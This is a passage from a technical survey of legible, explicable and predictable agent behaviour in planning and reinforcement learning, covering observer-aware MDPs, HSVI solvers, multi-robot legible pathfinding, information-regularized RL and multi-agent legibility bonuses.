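In a larger maze, where the goals are further from the visible row, an agent heading for the left goal behaves more strangely. It enters the row at its leftmost cell, then leaves and comes back several times before moving on. Any doubt the observer still has about the goal reduces the agent's reward at each hidden step that follows, so the agent first removes as much doubt as it can. Leaving the row is also evidence for the left goal, because an agent with another goal might have moved to the next visible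 cell instead. The softmax observer treats each return as further evidence for the left goal. A person might conclude that the agent was lost, but the experiments included no people.

In a third maze, two paths lead to the left goal, and the longer one has more visible cells. The agent takes the shorter path if the observer always sees it in a visible cell, but the longer one if she sees it there only half the time. At that detection rate, the agent has a 50% chance of being seen at least once on a path with one visible cell and an 88% chance on a path with three. The observer initially considers the longer path less likely, so her belief changes more gradually there.

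The table compares the PO-OAMDP policy with the observer's own softmax policy and the optimal policy for the ordinary task. Each value is a total penalty under that row's criterion, so values closer to 0 are better. For legibility and action predictability, the criterion also includes the ordinary move penalties, which give the agent a reason to finish. The last two columns show the move penalties alone.

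| Task | PO-OAMDP | Softmax | Optimal | Move costs, PO-OAMDP | Move costs, optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legibility, left goal | −3.59 | −6.76 | −4.12 | −0.15 | −0.13 |
| Legibility, middle goal | −3.10 | −7.59 | −3.56 | −0.18 | −0.11 |
| Legibility, seen half the time | −3.02 | −4.32 | −3.26 | −0.10 | −0.08 |
| Explicability | −1.05 | −3.09 | −1.51 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
| Action predictability | −1.61 | −6.30 | −3.41 | −0.13 | −0.13 |
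| State predictability | −2.46 | −10.99 | −8.40 | −0.17 | −0.13 |

The PO-OAMDP policy scores best in every row, as expected, because it optimises the criterion that the table measures. The softmax policy is a weak baseline because it makes unnecessary moves. Compared with the optimal policy, the PO-OAMDP policy improves legibility by only 13% in the first two rows and 7% in the third, but it improves explicability and predictability by 30% to 71%. With the discount factor of 0.99, the move costs correspond to about 16 moves instead of 14 for the left goal, and about 20 instead of 12 for the middle goal.

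### Solving it with upper and lower bounds

To compute these policies, Lepers and colleagues adapted heuristic search value iteration (HSVI), a POMDP solver. HSVI keeps an upper and a lower bound on the value of each situation and narrows the gap between them:

1. From the starting pair ⟨s, b⟩, choose the action that looks best according to the upper bounds.
2. Among its possible outcomes, follow the one that contributes most to the remaining uncertainty.
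3. Update both bounds at each pair along the way, going out and coming back.
4. Repeat until the two bounds at the start are almost equal. In the experiments the limit was 0.001, or one hour.

In a POMDP, HSVI relies on convexity to bound the values of many beliefs at once. Like OAMDP values, PO-OAMDP values can jump between neighbouring beliefs, so the adapted HSVI stores separate bounds for each pair it visits.

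The usual starting bounds don't apply either. A naive lower bound assumes that the agent earns the worst possible reward for ever, which at γ = 0.99 is 100 times the worst single reward. Lepers and colleagues split the reward into a part R_s that ignores the belief and a part R_b that depends on it, and use the fact that any policy π which reaches the goal collects R_b only until it arrives:

V*(s, b) ≥ V_s^π(s) + min R_b × (expected number of steps to the goal under π).

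On the two-goal grid, each move costs 0.01 and the belief penalty is at most 1.41. The naive lower bound at the start is −142, while the new one is about −7 because A is five steps away. If the observer's belief is assumed to be perfect throughout, only the cost of the shortest route remains, which gives an upper bound of about −0.05.

Lepers and colleagues describe the speed-up from these bounds as significant, though the detailed results are a little less clear. The new bounds usually gave better answers at any given time, especially for legibility and explicability, but the curves for the two methods sometimes crossed. The solver converged much faster for predictability, probably because that maze has fewer open spaces and so fewer routes.

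### Plans that leave at most j goals possible

An earlier paper, *A Unified Framework for Planning in Adversarial and Cooperative Environments* (Kulkarni, Srivastava and Kambhampati, 2018), models the observer's belief without probabilities, as the set of all states consistent with her observations. Actions are deterministic, and each pair of an action and its resulting state produces one observation, but different pairs may produce the same one. A plan is j-legible if it reaches the true goal and the observer's final set of states is compatible with at most j of the candidate goals.

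Suppose the observer of the two-goal grid can tell a sideways step from a vertical one, but not its direction. After two sideways and three vertical steps, both A and B are possible, so the plan is only 2-legible. No plan can do better, since every route to A has a mirror image that ends at B. But if the agent steps Left into view of a camera at (−1,0), the observer knows that one more sideways step can't take it to B's column, so the sideways route becomes 1-legible. The upwards route doesn't pass the camera and stays 2-legible.

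Making the goal clear early doesn't improve legibility under this definition, because the observer receives all her observations after the plan has ended. If she could see every state, both routes would be 1-legible. Kulkarni and colleagues describe a robot that assembles either chairs or tables and can make its aim clearer by picking up the seat before the legs. That order helps someone who is watching live, but it doesn't change which goals remain possible at the end.

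The agent can also change how much the observer sees. In one demonstration, a person watched a physical robot add either sugar or salt to a cup. To make the ingredient clear, the robot first asked the person to pass the sugar, which drew their attention to the container. To hide the ingredient, it asked them to stir something.

Deciding whether such a plan exists is EXPSPACE-complete, which means it can take memory exponential in the length of the problem's description. Four true-or-false facts give 16 possible states but 65,536 sets of states. Without an observer, classical planning is only PSPACE-complete.

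Kulkarni and colleagues tested their search on 35 small problems with five candidate goals, where the plan could leave up to three goals possible. The search took an average of 14 seconds in a storage domain, 204 seconds with blocks and 383 seconds for a robot with a gripper. They report 3 of the 15 block problems and 1 of the 10 gripper problems as unsolvable, but they ran only the first stage, which doesn't cover every possibility, so a legible plan may still exist for some of these.

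*Signaling Friends and Head-Faking Enemies Simultaneously* (2019) extends the idea to a friendly and a hostile observer who watch the same plan. In its tests on standard planning domains, the hostile observer saw only the type of each action, while the friendly one also saw which objects the action involved. This difference lets the plan inform the friendly observer while misleading the hostile one.

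### Legible paths for many robots

Bernardini, Fagnani and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing pathfinding for goal legibility and recognition in cooperative partially observable environments*, consider a supervisor who monitors many identical robots in a warehouse. The robots all enter at one point and go to different destinations, and sensors cover only part of the floor. The supervisor may start watching a robot at any moment, so she may not have seen its first moves.

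Their planner jointly designs the robots' paths, one for each destination, and a table that the supervisor uses to match sequences of observations to destinations. A set of paths is s-legible if she can identify the destination from what she observes during any s consecutive moves. This requires that no path has s hidden moves in a row and that no two paths share a stretch of s moves that looks the same to her. The legibility delay is the smallest s for which the set is s-legible.

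On the two-goal grid with full visibility, the sideways routes to A and B share no moves, so the delay is 1. The two upwards routes share their first three moves, so the delay is 4. With the sideways routes and the table, a supervisor who sees one step Up in A's column knows that the robot is going to A. A softmax observer who started watching at that moment would give A a probability of only 0.62, because an agent heading for B might also step Up there. The table gives certainty only if the supervisor has it and every robot keeps to its assigned path.

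Hidden moves can considerably lengthen the delay before an observer can identify a robot's destination. In one of Bernardini and colleagues' examples, two robots each make five moves and share only the third. If every move is visible, any two consecutive moves identify the destination. If the second and fourth are hidden, a supervisor who starts watching at the second move sees nothing, then the shared move, then nothing, for either robot, so she needs a fourth observation. She also has to know when a robot makes a hidden move, because each one counts as an observation of "nothing".

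For a delay of 1, the planner needs paths that share no visible moves and contain no hidden ones. Finding them is a maximum-flow problem, a standard problem about how much can pass through a network. The planner sends one unit of flow to each destination, and each connection can carry only one unit. For longer delays, it builds a larger network whose connections represent stretches of s moves, so two paths conflict if they share a stretch. When some moves are hidden, merging all stretches that look the same can create routes that don't exist on the real floor. Bernardini and colleagues therefore merge stretches only if they look the same and end in the same place, and they add connections that act as bottlenecks wherever paths would look alike. The same method can find the lowest-cost set of paths for a given delay, or the shortest delay within a given cost limit.

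They tested it on grids of 900 locations, with obstacles in 10% to 30% of them and 30% to 90% of the connections visible. They report that the method was as effective there as with full visibility. The larger network can still take a lot of computation to build, because the number of possible stretches can grow exponentially with s. If a robot has three ways to continue from every location, 243 stretches of five moves start from each one. A doctoral thesis on the same approach, *Goal Legibility and Recognition for Anonymous Multi-Agent Pathfinding Systems*, notes that these methods can become computationally demanding. It proposes a variant in which the observer watches each agent from its point of entry, so the planner only has to keep the beginnings of the paths distinct.

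## How can a learning agent be trained to be legible?

Value iteration and AO* start out knowing a task's transition probabilities and rewards. A reinforcement learning (RL) agent has to learn by trial and error instead. In Q-learning, a common RL method, the agent keeps an estimate Q(s, a) for each state and action and updates it after every step:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)], where the maximum is over the next actions a′.

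Here r is the reward the agent just received, and η sets how far each new experience moves the estimate. Policy-gradient methods adjust the policy directly, making an action more likely if it led to more reward than expected.

Neither method takes an observer into account, so on the two-goal grid an agent could learn the sideways route, the upwards route or a mixture of the two. Researchers have tried three ways of including an observer: adding a bonus for informative actions during training, using a model of the observer to adjust the agent's choices after training, and letting an observer's guesses determine the reward.

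### A bonus for informative actions

Strouse, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization*, wanted an agent to learn to reveal or hide its goal while training alone, for cases where practising with a partner would be expensive or dangerous. Their agent maximises

expected reward + w × I(A; G | S).

(They call the weight β, but w avoids confusion with the observer's rationality parameter.) The second term is the mutual information between action and goal given the state. It measures how much an action tells someone about the goal, on average, if they already know the state:

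The mutual information between action and goal given the state, I(A; G | S), is the average of log [π(a | s, g) / π₀(a | s)] over the goals, states and actions that occur during training.

The agent's policy for goal g is π(a | s, g). The base policy π₀(a | s) is the average of these policies over all goals, weighted by how often each goal comes up.

Bayes' rule shows why this bonus encourages informative actions. If an observer knows the agent's policy for every goal and starts from the prior ρ(g), then after she sees action a in state s, her belief in g is ρ(g) × π(a | s, g) / π₀(a | s). The ratio inside the logarithm is the factor by which the action multiplies her belief in the true goal. If her belief goes from 0.5 to 1, the bonus is 1 bit. If it stays at 0.5, the bonus is zero. To increase the bonus, the agent has to choose actions that are common under its own goal and rare under the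 others.

Suppose an agent at (0,0) on the grid steps Left with probability p when it is heading for A and Right with probability p when it is heading for B. Under either goal, it steps Up with probability 1 − p, so Up gives no information about the goal, while Left and Right each give 1 bit. The average is p bits. With a positive w, the agent learns to set p to 1. A negative w turns the information term into a penalty, so the agent sets p to 0 and steps Up whatever its goal. The information can't fall below zero, and it reaches zero only where the policies for all goals are identical, so that no observer could learn anything about the goal from the action.

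This formula doesn't require the actions to look natural. An agent that always steps Up when heading for A and Right when heading for B also earns 1 bit at (0,0), and both steps are efficient. But a step Up gives the softmax observer no information about the goal, because it suits both goals. The agent has in effect made up a code in which Up means A. Strouse and colleagues note that their agent may go up under one goal as long as it doesn't do so under the other, and a person who has never seen the agent before wouldn't know which goal that is.

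### The training loop

Strouse and colleagues use a policy-gradient method called REINFORCE:

1. Draw a goal and a starting state at random, and run the current policy for one episode.
2. At each step, compute how far the policy for this goal is from the base policy. The measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of the logarithm above over the agent's possible actions.
3. Add w times this divergence to the ordinary reward.
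4. Make each action more likely if the modified reward that followed it was higher than a learned estimate predicted, and less likely if it was lower.
5. Also adjust the policy directly to increase the divergence in the current state, or to reduce it if w is negative.
6. Update the estimate and start a new episode.

Step 4 leads the agent towards states where it can act informatively later, and step 5 changes its action in the current state.

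The bonus assumes that an observer can see the agent's actions, but often she can't, for instance when the actions are forces in a robot's joints. Strouse and colleagues offer a second version that uses the mutual information between states and goals, I(S; G). The agent counts how often it visits each state under each goal and earns a larger bonus in states that are typical of its current goal. Suppose the agent takes one route to A and its mirror image to B. On the sideways route, the agent enters each cell under only one goal, so it earns 1 bit per step. On the upwards route, the first three cells are common to both goals, which lowers the average to 0.4 bits. The disadvantage is the counting, which is easy on a small grid but needs an approximation when states are continuous.

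### Does the bonus help another agent?

To test the bonus, Strouse and colleagues trained an agent called Alice, then froze Alice's policy and trained another agent, Bob, who had to work out the goal by watching Alice. They used a 5 × 5 grid with goals in the top corners, and each agent started in a random cell. The correct goal was worth +1 and the wrong one −1. A recurrent neural network, which carries information from one step to the next, used Alice's positions and actions to give Bob a running estimate of the goal.

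With w = 0.025, Alice signalled the goal with the first action from any starting cell, mostly by moving sideways. With w = −0.025, Alice went up as far as possible and turned only when the shortest path required it. These weights are too small to make a detour worthwhile. The discount factor was 0.8, so earning a full bit at every step forever would add only 0.125 to the return, which is less than the discounted reward for reaching a goal 8 steps away, the longest distance on this grid.

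Strouse and colleagues trained five Alices for each setting and ten Bobs for each Alice, and reported the best of each ten Bobs. Bob took about 30% longer to reach the goal when Alice hid the goal than when she shared it. Without a bonus, Bob's results were in between, but closer to those for sharing. Bob's performance hardly varied when Alice shared the goal but varied a lot when she hid it.

A second game tested whether Alice would give up reward. Each agent needed a key to open a door, and Alice could pick up either the key for the correct door or a master key that took longer to reach but opened both doors. With w = −0.25, Alice learned to fetch the master key in about half of the training runs. Bob then reached the door first or tied much less than half the time, whereas he nearly always did so when Alice had no bonus or a positive one. With w = 0.25, Alice took the shortest path. The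 game therefore shows that the bonus can make an agent give up reward to hide its goal, but it doesn't test whether an agent would give up reward to reveal it.

Bob also had 200,000 training steps to learn how one particular Alice behaved, so any code that Alice had developed would have worked. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well a stranger would understand Alice. Alice couldn't adapt to Bob either, whereas *Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) deals with settings where several agents learn.

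### A bonus for reducing the observer's uncertainty

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Improvement and Evaluation of the Policy Legibility in Reinforcement Learning*, explicitly model an observer who is trying to infer the agent's goal. At each step, the agent's bonus is the drop in the entropy of the observer's belief, which measures how uncertain she is. With two goals, entropy is 1 bit at 50–50 and 0 when she is certain. The observer updates her belief by Bayes' rule and expects the agent to behave like one that learned without a bonus, so the agent can't earn the bonus with signals only it understands.

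On the grid, a first step Left lowers the entropy by 0.47 bits and a first step Up doesn't change it. But the bonuses along a route add up to the total drop in entropy from start to finish, no matter when the drop happens. The sideways route earns 0.96 bits and the upwards route earns 0.87, even though the observer learns nothing during the first three steps of the upwards route. The bonus clearly favours early signals only when it is discounted. With γ = 0.9, the sideways route earns 0.90 and the upwards route earns 0.61.

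The bonus also rewards certainty when the observer is wrong. If an agent heading for A first steps Right, the observer's belief that the goal is B rises to 0.88 and the agent gets the same 0.47-bit bonus. The agent loses this bonus when it turns round, but discounting makes the loss slightly smaller than the gain, so mainly the wasted steps discourage such a move.

Liu and colleagues add this bonus to Q-learning and show one example in a maze with six exits. When the agent learns without the bonus, the observer is likely to think between steps 7 and 9 that it is going to exit B, and she doesn't recognise the true exit, F, until step 11. With the bonus, she recognises it at step 8. The bonus depends on the observer's belief, but the learning rule stores values only for states and actions, so it has the same problem as ordinary value iteration in an OAMDP. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that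 the choice of belief function affects whether learning converges.

### Adjusting a policy after training

Persiani and Hellström make the agent legible after training, which they leave unchanged. Their agent first learns a fixed set of policies. It then adjusts its Q-values with the memoryless score described earlier, α times the logarithm of the observer's belief after one action. Here the belief is about which policy in the set the agent is following. The adjustment lowers the value of any action that would leave the observer unsure.

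The weight α sets how much task reward the agent gives up to be more legible. If the agent chooses by the softmax rule, the adjustment multiplies each action's softmax weight by the observer's belief raised to the power α × β. At (0,0) on the grid with β = 1, an agent heading for A steps Left with probability 0.44 at α = 0, 0.60 at α = 1 and 0.94 at α = 5.

When goals are equally likely, Strouse and colleagues' bonus is the average of the same logarithm plus a constant. Unlike in their method, the observer's expectations here come from the original policies and stay fixed, so the agent can't change what an action means by taking it more or less often. But only Strouse and colleagues' agent learns to seek out states where it can be clearer.

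In a 7 × 7 grid with goals in three of the corners, the agent under its ordinary policies walked to a wall next to the goal and then followed it. With α = 1, the agent chose the wall that didn't also lead to another goal. For one of the goals, it walked through the middle of the grid to keep away from the other two.

### Legibility without goal locations

Earlier work on legible RL, including work by Bied and Chetouani and by Zhao and colleagues, required a goal location and a way to measure the distance to it. This suits a robot arm that reaches for a bottle but not a robot that patrols a building, because patrolling has no end point. Persiani and Hellström call a policy legible if an observer can tell it apart from a set of other policies. Under this definition, rewards can lie anywhere, in regions of any shape, and a goal location is the special case of a region the agent enters once.

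Their main test has no goals. An agent moves through tunnels 200 cells long and 12 cells wide, and at each step it can shift one cell up or down or stay level. It earns 1 point for each cell of its own colour. If it hits an obstacle, it loses 10 points and the episode ends. Cells of other colours give it no points, so an ordinary agent crosses them whenever they are in the way.

Persiani and Hellström trained a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates Q-values, on 30,000 random tunnels that each had only one colour. They then overlaid four such tunnels with the same obstacles and ran the network once for each colour, which gave them four policies from a single round of training. The observer used the same network, and the legible agent had to show which colour it was after. The table shows averages over 200 episodes, with rewards given as fractions of the most the agent could have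 collected.

| α | Own colour | Other colours | Reached the end | Observer's belief in the true policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.21 | 0.95 | 0.36 |
| 0.5 | 0.76 | 0.15 | 0.96 | 0.44 |
| 1 | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.95 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.92 | 0.48 |
| 5 | 0.75 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.51 |

The adjusted agent kept away from other colours, though nothing in the adjustment refers to colours. The blue policy would cross a blue patch, so an agent that crosses one makes the observer believe more strongly that it is following the blue policy.

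Most of the benefit comes at low values of α. At α = 0.5, the observer's belief is 0.44, and the agent loses 0.04 of its own reward and finishes 3 fewer tunnels in every 100. Raising α from 1 to 5 increases the belief by only 0.03, while the share of failed runs rises from 5% to 13%. The size of the penalty helps explain the failures. At α = 5, the agent loses 6.9 points for an action that leaves the observer's belief at 0.25, which is chance with four colours. That is not much less than the 10 points it loses for an obstacle. At α = 0.5, the penalty for the same action is 0.7 points, less than one coloured cell is worth. In some layouts, an agent with a high α never crossed its own colour, even when there were no obstacles.

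A belief of 0.51 looks low, partly because the observer judges each action separately. With three actions and four policies, at least two policies must prefer the same action in any state, so one action often can't identify the policy. A person who watched the agent for 200 steps could combine evidence from many actions and would probably become more certain, with or without the adjustment. The test doesn't measure how much sooner the adjustment would let her recognise the colour.

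### The Mirror Agent Model

Persiani and Hellström (2026) present this method as part of a broader design in *The Mirror Agent Model*. They posted the paper in September 2026, but it is probably older work, because it repeats the tunnel results and its references end in 2022.

In this design, the agent has a probabilistic model of how it acts and a copy that stands for the observer. The copy has the same structure but may contain different probabilities. For instance, the copy gives every policy the same prior, while the agent's model gives the true policy a probability of 1. The agent tries to keep the two models close. It becomes legible if it compares their goals and predictable if it compares their plans.

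The agent can also use the copy to decide what to say. Persiani and Hellström describe a robot that announces some of the actions it has planned, starting with those that would most increase the observer's belief in its true plan. They report that people in a user study guessed the robot's goal much faster this way than when it announced its actions from first to last or from last to first. The most informative announcements were usually about actions that directly achieve part of the goal.

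In the new part of the paper, the tunnel agent also gives visual explanations by highlighting the cells that would best help the observer identify its policy. In the examples, it highlights its own colour and the obstacles but not the other colours. These results are preliminary and include no measurements.

With the copy, the agent doesn't have to learn how a particular observer thinks, but this approach assumes that she reasons the way the agent does. Persiani and Hellström write that this may not hold in general, and suggest that the agent could tell people about its model or discuss it with them first. The method allows the observer's Q-values to differ from the agent's, but they were the same in the tunnel and grid tests.

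### Learning from people's guesses

A designer can avoid modelling the observer by putting a person in the training loop. Busch, Grizou and colleagues (2017) did this with thirty people and a humanoid robot in *Learning Legible Motion from Human–Robot Interactions*. The robot reached for and pressed one of several coloured buttons. The person had to press a button of the same colour as soon as they felt confident which one the robot was going for.

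The robot earned its reward for completing the joint task quickly and correctly. The reward did not measure legibility, but clearer movements let the person start sooner, so the robot learned to move more clearly. An earlier paper, *Facilitating Intention Prediction for Humans by Optimizing Robot Motions* (Stulp, Grizou and colleagues, 2015), describes the learning method as policy improvement with stochastic optimisation, in which the robot tries random variations of its movement and shifts towards those that worked well. *An Actor-Critic Approach for Legible Robot Motion Planner* (Zhao, Fan and colleagues, 2020) describes what appears to be the same method, in which the learner adjusts the weights of a formula that shapes the movement. The cost function depends on how efficiently the user guesses, how robust the movement is and how much energy it takes.

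Busch and colleagues also found that a movement the robot had optimised for one person was more legible to others. This suggests that the robot had learned something more general than a private code, which it and its partner could easily have developed after many repetitions, as Alice and Bob could. How widely the legibility carried over depended on how the researchers represented the policy.

The number of trials limits this approach. Alice needed 100,000 steps to learn a 25-cell grid, more than any volunteer would sit through. Busch and colleagues needed far fewer trials because their robot only had to improve the shape of a reaching movement. A policy with separate choices in thousands of states would need much more feedback.

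### Replacing the person with an algorithm

Bied and Chetouani (2020), in *Integrating an Observer in Interactive Reinforcement Learning to Learn Legible Trajectories*, also put an observer into the training loop, in their case a program. It estimates how likely the agent is to be heading for the target goal and gives feedback that adds to the agent's reward. They tried three observer programs. According to Liu and colleagues, the extra rewards drew on distance to the goal, the cost of the path so far compared with an optimal path, and the legibility function of Dragan and colleagues.

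If the agent starts at (−1,0) and walks straight up, an observer who judges by distance will favour A, while one who compares costs will stay undecided.

In five test environments, Bied and Chetouani found that agents with observer feedback learned significantly more legible trajectories than a Q-learning agent without it. They scored legibility with a formula, so some of the improvement may arise because the feedback and the formula reward similar things.

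Zhao and colleagues replace the person with a neural network that learns alongside the robot. The network reads the last 10 positions of a robot arm's hand and predicts the next 20. Training goes as follows:

1. Train the robot's policy to reach its goals quickly, without regard to the predictor.
2. Train the predictor on the movements that the policy produced.
3. Train the policy again, now with an added reward if the predicted path comes closer to the true goal than to any other.
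4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, so that the policy and the predictor adapt to each other.

The legibility reward at time step t depends on d₀, the shortest distance between the predicted path and the true goal, and dᵢ, the same distance for another goal:

r_leg = exp(−t/30) × ln(1 + |d₀ − dᵢ| / (d₀ + 1)), with a minus sign if the other goal is nearer.

The robot receives the lowest value over all the other goals, so its reward depends on the most confusing one. Zhao and colleagues multiply this reward by 30 and add it to the task reward, which includes 300 for reaching the goal and −30 for a collision. Suppose the predicted path passes 5 cm from the true goal and 25 cm from the nearest alternative. The robot receives about 5.2 points at the start of the movement but only 1.9 at step 30, so it gains more by being clear early.

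Because the policy and the predictor learn together, they could develop signals that people can't read. The reward makes this harder because the predicted path has to pass near the true goal in physical space. The predictor is also deliberately small, with two layers of 8 units each. Zhao and colleagues assume that if such a simple network can anticipate a movement, a person can quickly learn to do so too. They used no human data in training, then tested the finished movements with people.

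### Which observers do inverse reinforcement learning?

Each observer above chooses from a list or reacts to a prediction. None recovers a reward function from behaviour, as inverse reinforcement learning does.

| Work | Who interprets the behaviour | What the observer infers |
|---|---|---|
| Strouse and colleagues | A network that learns by ordinary RL, after the agent's training | Which of two goals |
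| Liu and colleagues | A Bayesian observer | Which of six exits |
| Persiani and Hellström | A Bayesian observer | Which of the agent's known policies |
| Busch and colleagues | A person | Which button |
| Bied and Chetouani | A program | How likely the target goal is |
| Zhao and colleagues | A network that learns with the agent | Where the hand will go next |

An observer that chooses the agent's purpose from a list needs much less computation than one that uses inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), but it can't discover a purpose that isn't on the list. Persiani and Hellström's observer needs one pass through the network for each candidate policy. Faria and colleagues' IRL learner compares possible rewards by their Q-values, so it has to solve the task again for every reward it considers. An agent that used such a learner for its training bonus would have to wait for this search at every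 step. Faria and colleagues use theirs on finished examples, outside the agent's own planning.

IRL can also help build the observer before the agent starts training. *SLOT-V* (2022), a paper on robot arms, describes an earlier method that uses human demonstrations and IRL to train a network to predict, from part of a movement, which goal an observer expects. That prediction then supplies the reward for ordinary RL. The network predicts only a goal, and *SLOT-V* notes that good demonstrations of legible movement can be hard to obtain.

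In related research, the person infers a reward function. The robot in *Here's What I've Learned* (2021) learns what a person wants by asking questions, each made up of several possible movements. It chooses these movements partly to show the person its current estimate of their reward function. Inferring that estimate is closer to IRL than guessing which button a robot will press, because a reward function can weigh many things at once.

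## What happens when several agents must read one another?

When the observer has its own task, a clear action helps only to the extent that the observer can use the information. Suppose two agents on the grid have to meet at A, and only the leader, at (0,0), knows the goal. The follower moves after seeing each of the leader's moves. If the follower starts beside the leader, it can walk along with it, and the team needs five rounds whether the leader goes sideways or upwards first. Now suppose the follower starts at B and waits there until it has some evidence of the goal. If the leader moves left first, the follower sets off at once, and the team again needs five rounds. If the leader takes the upwards route, the follower doesn't set off until round 4 and arrives in round 7, so the legible route saves two rounds.

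An informative action can be worth taking even at a loss, if the partner responds to it. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example in which a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. Both players earn the total value, but only the person knows θ. If θ is 0.49, two staples are worth 1.02 and one of each is worth 1.00. But a robot that sees two staples concludes that staples are much better and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If it sees one of each, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. So making one of each loses 0.02 on the person's items and gains 4.1 on the robot's. The reward has no term for clarity, so if the robot had already decided what to make, making one of each would only lose the 0.02.

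### Building with a partner who has the wrong idea

An agent in an OAMDP has to calculate the observer's belief from its own behaviour, because the observer never acts. A partner who acts also gives evidence of what she believes. *Legible Action Selection in Human-Robot Collaboration* (Zhu, Gabler and Wollherr, 2017) uses this evidence in a LEGO assembly task. A robot and a person take turns placing bricks, and only the robot knows which of three shapes they are building. If the person places a brick that fits only one of the other shapes, the robot can tell which shape she thinks they are building.

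The model is a hidden-goal MDP, a POMDP in which only the goal is hidden from the agent. The hidden goal is the shape the person expects. After each move, the robot's reward is the probability that she now expects the true shape, minus a weighted penalty for the probability that she expects a wrong one.

The modeled person judges only the robot's latest move and tends to keep her current belief. Suppose she believes in the wrong one of three shapes, with a weight of 0.6 on that shape and 0.2 on each of the other two. If the robot makes a move that is three times as likely for the true shape as for the others, the true shape only ties with the one she believed in, at 0.43 each.

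Solving a hidden-goal MDP exactly is PSPACE-complete even when actions never fail, so Zhu and colleagues take a shortcut:

1. Before the task, the robot uses Q-learning to find a legible policy against each wrong shape, as if the person would never give up that shape.
2. During the task, it updates its estimate of her belief from the bricks she places, and follows the policy against the most probable wrong shape.
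3. Once the true shape is probable enough, it goes back to building efficiently.

The robot gives up efficiency for clarity only while its partner seems confused. But each policy distinguishes the true shape from just one wrong shape, so a move that rules out that shape may make a third look more likely.

Ten people each did 18 runs, split among three versions of the robot. The first always placed the nearest brick, and the second used the legible method. The third was also legible, but it read the person's belief from a slider they set after each robot move. Zhu and colleagues asked the teams to keep the total travel distance short, because otherwise the three versions would hardly have differed. Participants rated the legible robot as more helpful and more efficient (p = 0.0013 for efficiency) than the nearest-brick robot. On average, teams with a legible robot finished in fewer steps,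 and the people settled on the right shape sooner and made fewer errors.

The significance tests cover only the questionnaire. The error rates leave out runs in which a person guessed the shape and made no errors, and in some of those the robot may have made the shape obvious straight away. Ratings for the two legible robots didn't differ significantly, which suggests that the robot learned about as much from the bricks people placed as from the sliding bar. Zhu and colleagues point out that they would need an equivalence test to establish this.

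### When the partner is still learning

The person in Zhu and colleagues' model follows a fixed rule, but if both partners are learning, the meaning of an action shifts as their policies change. A step Left is evidence for A only if a leader heading for B rarely steps Left, and early in training the leader steps more or less at random. By the time the follower has learned to read the leader, the leader may behave differently. Signalling also earns no reward until the follower responds to signals, and the follower has no reason to respond until the leader sends them.

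In *Learning to Communicate Implicitly by Actions*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2018) trained a guide and a listener in a game with three landmarks. Only the guide can see which landmark is the target, and both agents lose more reward the farther the listener is from it. With no other reward, the listener learned to ignore the guide and stand in the middle of the landmarks. When the guide also earned a bonus for bringing the listener's belief about the target closer to the truth, the guide went to the target and the listener followed.

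Tian and colleagues cope with shifting policies by alternating two steps. They freeze the policy and train a belief network on the games it produces, then freeze the belief network and train the policy with the bonus. They tested this on bidding in bridge, where partners can describe their cards only through their bids. Repeating the cycle worked better than training the belief network once. Agents without the bonus learned faster at first but fell behind later.

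### Beliefs about beliefs

*Active Legibility in Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) turns this kind of bonus into a general framework, Multi-Agent Active Legibility (MAAL). Its formal model, the Legible Interactive POMDP (LI-POMDP), is a simplified I-POMDP. Each agent has a goal of its own and keeps track of two beliefs, instead of full models of its teammates:

- what it thinks the other agents' goals are, which helps it choose how to cooperate
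- what it thinks the others believe about its own goal, which determines its legibility bonus.

With several teammates, the second belief is a weighted average, so an agent can make more effort to be clear to the teammates who most need to understand it. The reward for each step is

r + w [D(b) − D(b′)], with D(b) = −ln b(θ*),

where r is the task reward, b and b′ are the observer's beliefs before and after the action, and w is the weight on legibility. (The paper calls the weight β. It also prints the divergence D with its arguments reversed, which would make it infinite whenever the observer has any doubt.)

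On the grid, an agent heading for A earns 0.57w for a first step Left, earns nothing for a step Up, and loses 1.43w for a step Right. The entropy bonus described earlier would reward Right as much as Left.

Like the entropy bonus, this bonus favours early signals only slightly. In a team, the task itself gives agents a reason to signal early. In the paper's opening example, a leader and a follower must meet at one of several exits. If the leader takes its shortest route, the follower can't tell for five steps which of two exits the leader is heading for, and the pair makes 18 moves in total. If the leader takes a longer but clearer route, the follower can use a shortcut, and the total falls to 16.

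One reason for using this reward is that the PoLMDP score needs the optimal Q-values for every goal. In a team, those values depend on what teammates do, so they go out of date whenever a teammate learns. MAAL needs only a recogniser that turns observed actions into a belief about the goal. In the maze experiment, the follower uses Bayes' rule with its current estimate of how the leader behaves under each goal, and corrects that estimate when it finds out the true goal after each episode. If the agents train together, the leader can look up the follower's belief. MAAL therefore avoids solving the task in advance, but its recogniser must be given the true goals during training.

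### Could the bonus send an agent in circles?

A reward for intermediate steps can stop an agent from finishing its task. In the paper's example, an agent receives 100 for reaching its goal and 2 for each of two steps along the way. If it can repeat those steps forever, it never needs to finish. The paper therefore examines MAAL's total bonus over a loop that returns to its starting state, and argues that this total is at most zero if the observer always holds the same belief when the agent is in the same state.

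A Bayesian observer who remembers the past doesn't satisfy this condition. On the grid, if an agent in A's column at (−2,0) steps Up and back Down, the softmax observer's belief in A rises from 0.98 to 0.99, because both steps are more likely for an agent heading for A.

The argument also has a gap because it drops the discount factor, which is valid only if every bonus in the loop is positive. Suppose the agent steps Left from (0,0) and then steps back Right. The observer's belief goes from 0.50 to 0.88 and back, so the condition holds. With γ = 0.9, the agent gains 0.57w and then loses only 0.51w, for a net gain of about 0.06w.

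This is unlikely to matter in practice. The maze has a penalty of 0.1 for each move, so the two steps carry a total penalty of 0.19 and the loop is worthwhile only if w is above 3. The experiments used weights of 0.01 and 0.1. A bigger limitation is that the analysis considers one agent whose observer already has a settled way of interpreting it. It doesn't show that two agents who learn at the same time will reach a stable understanding.

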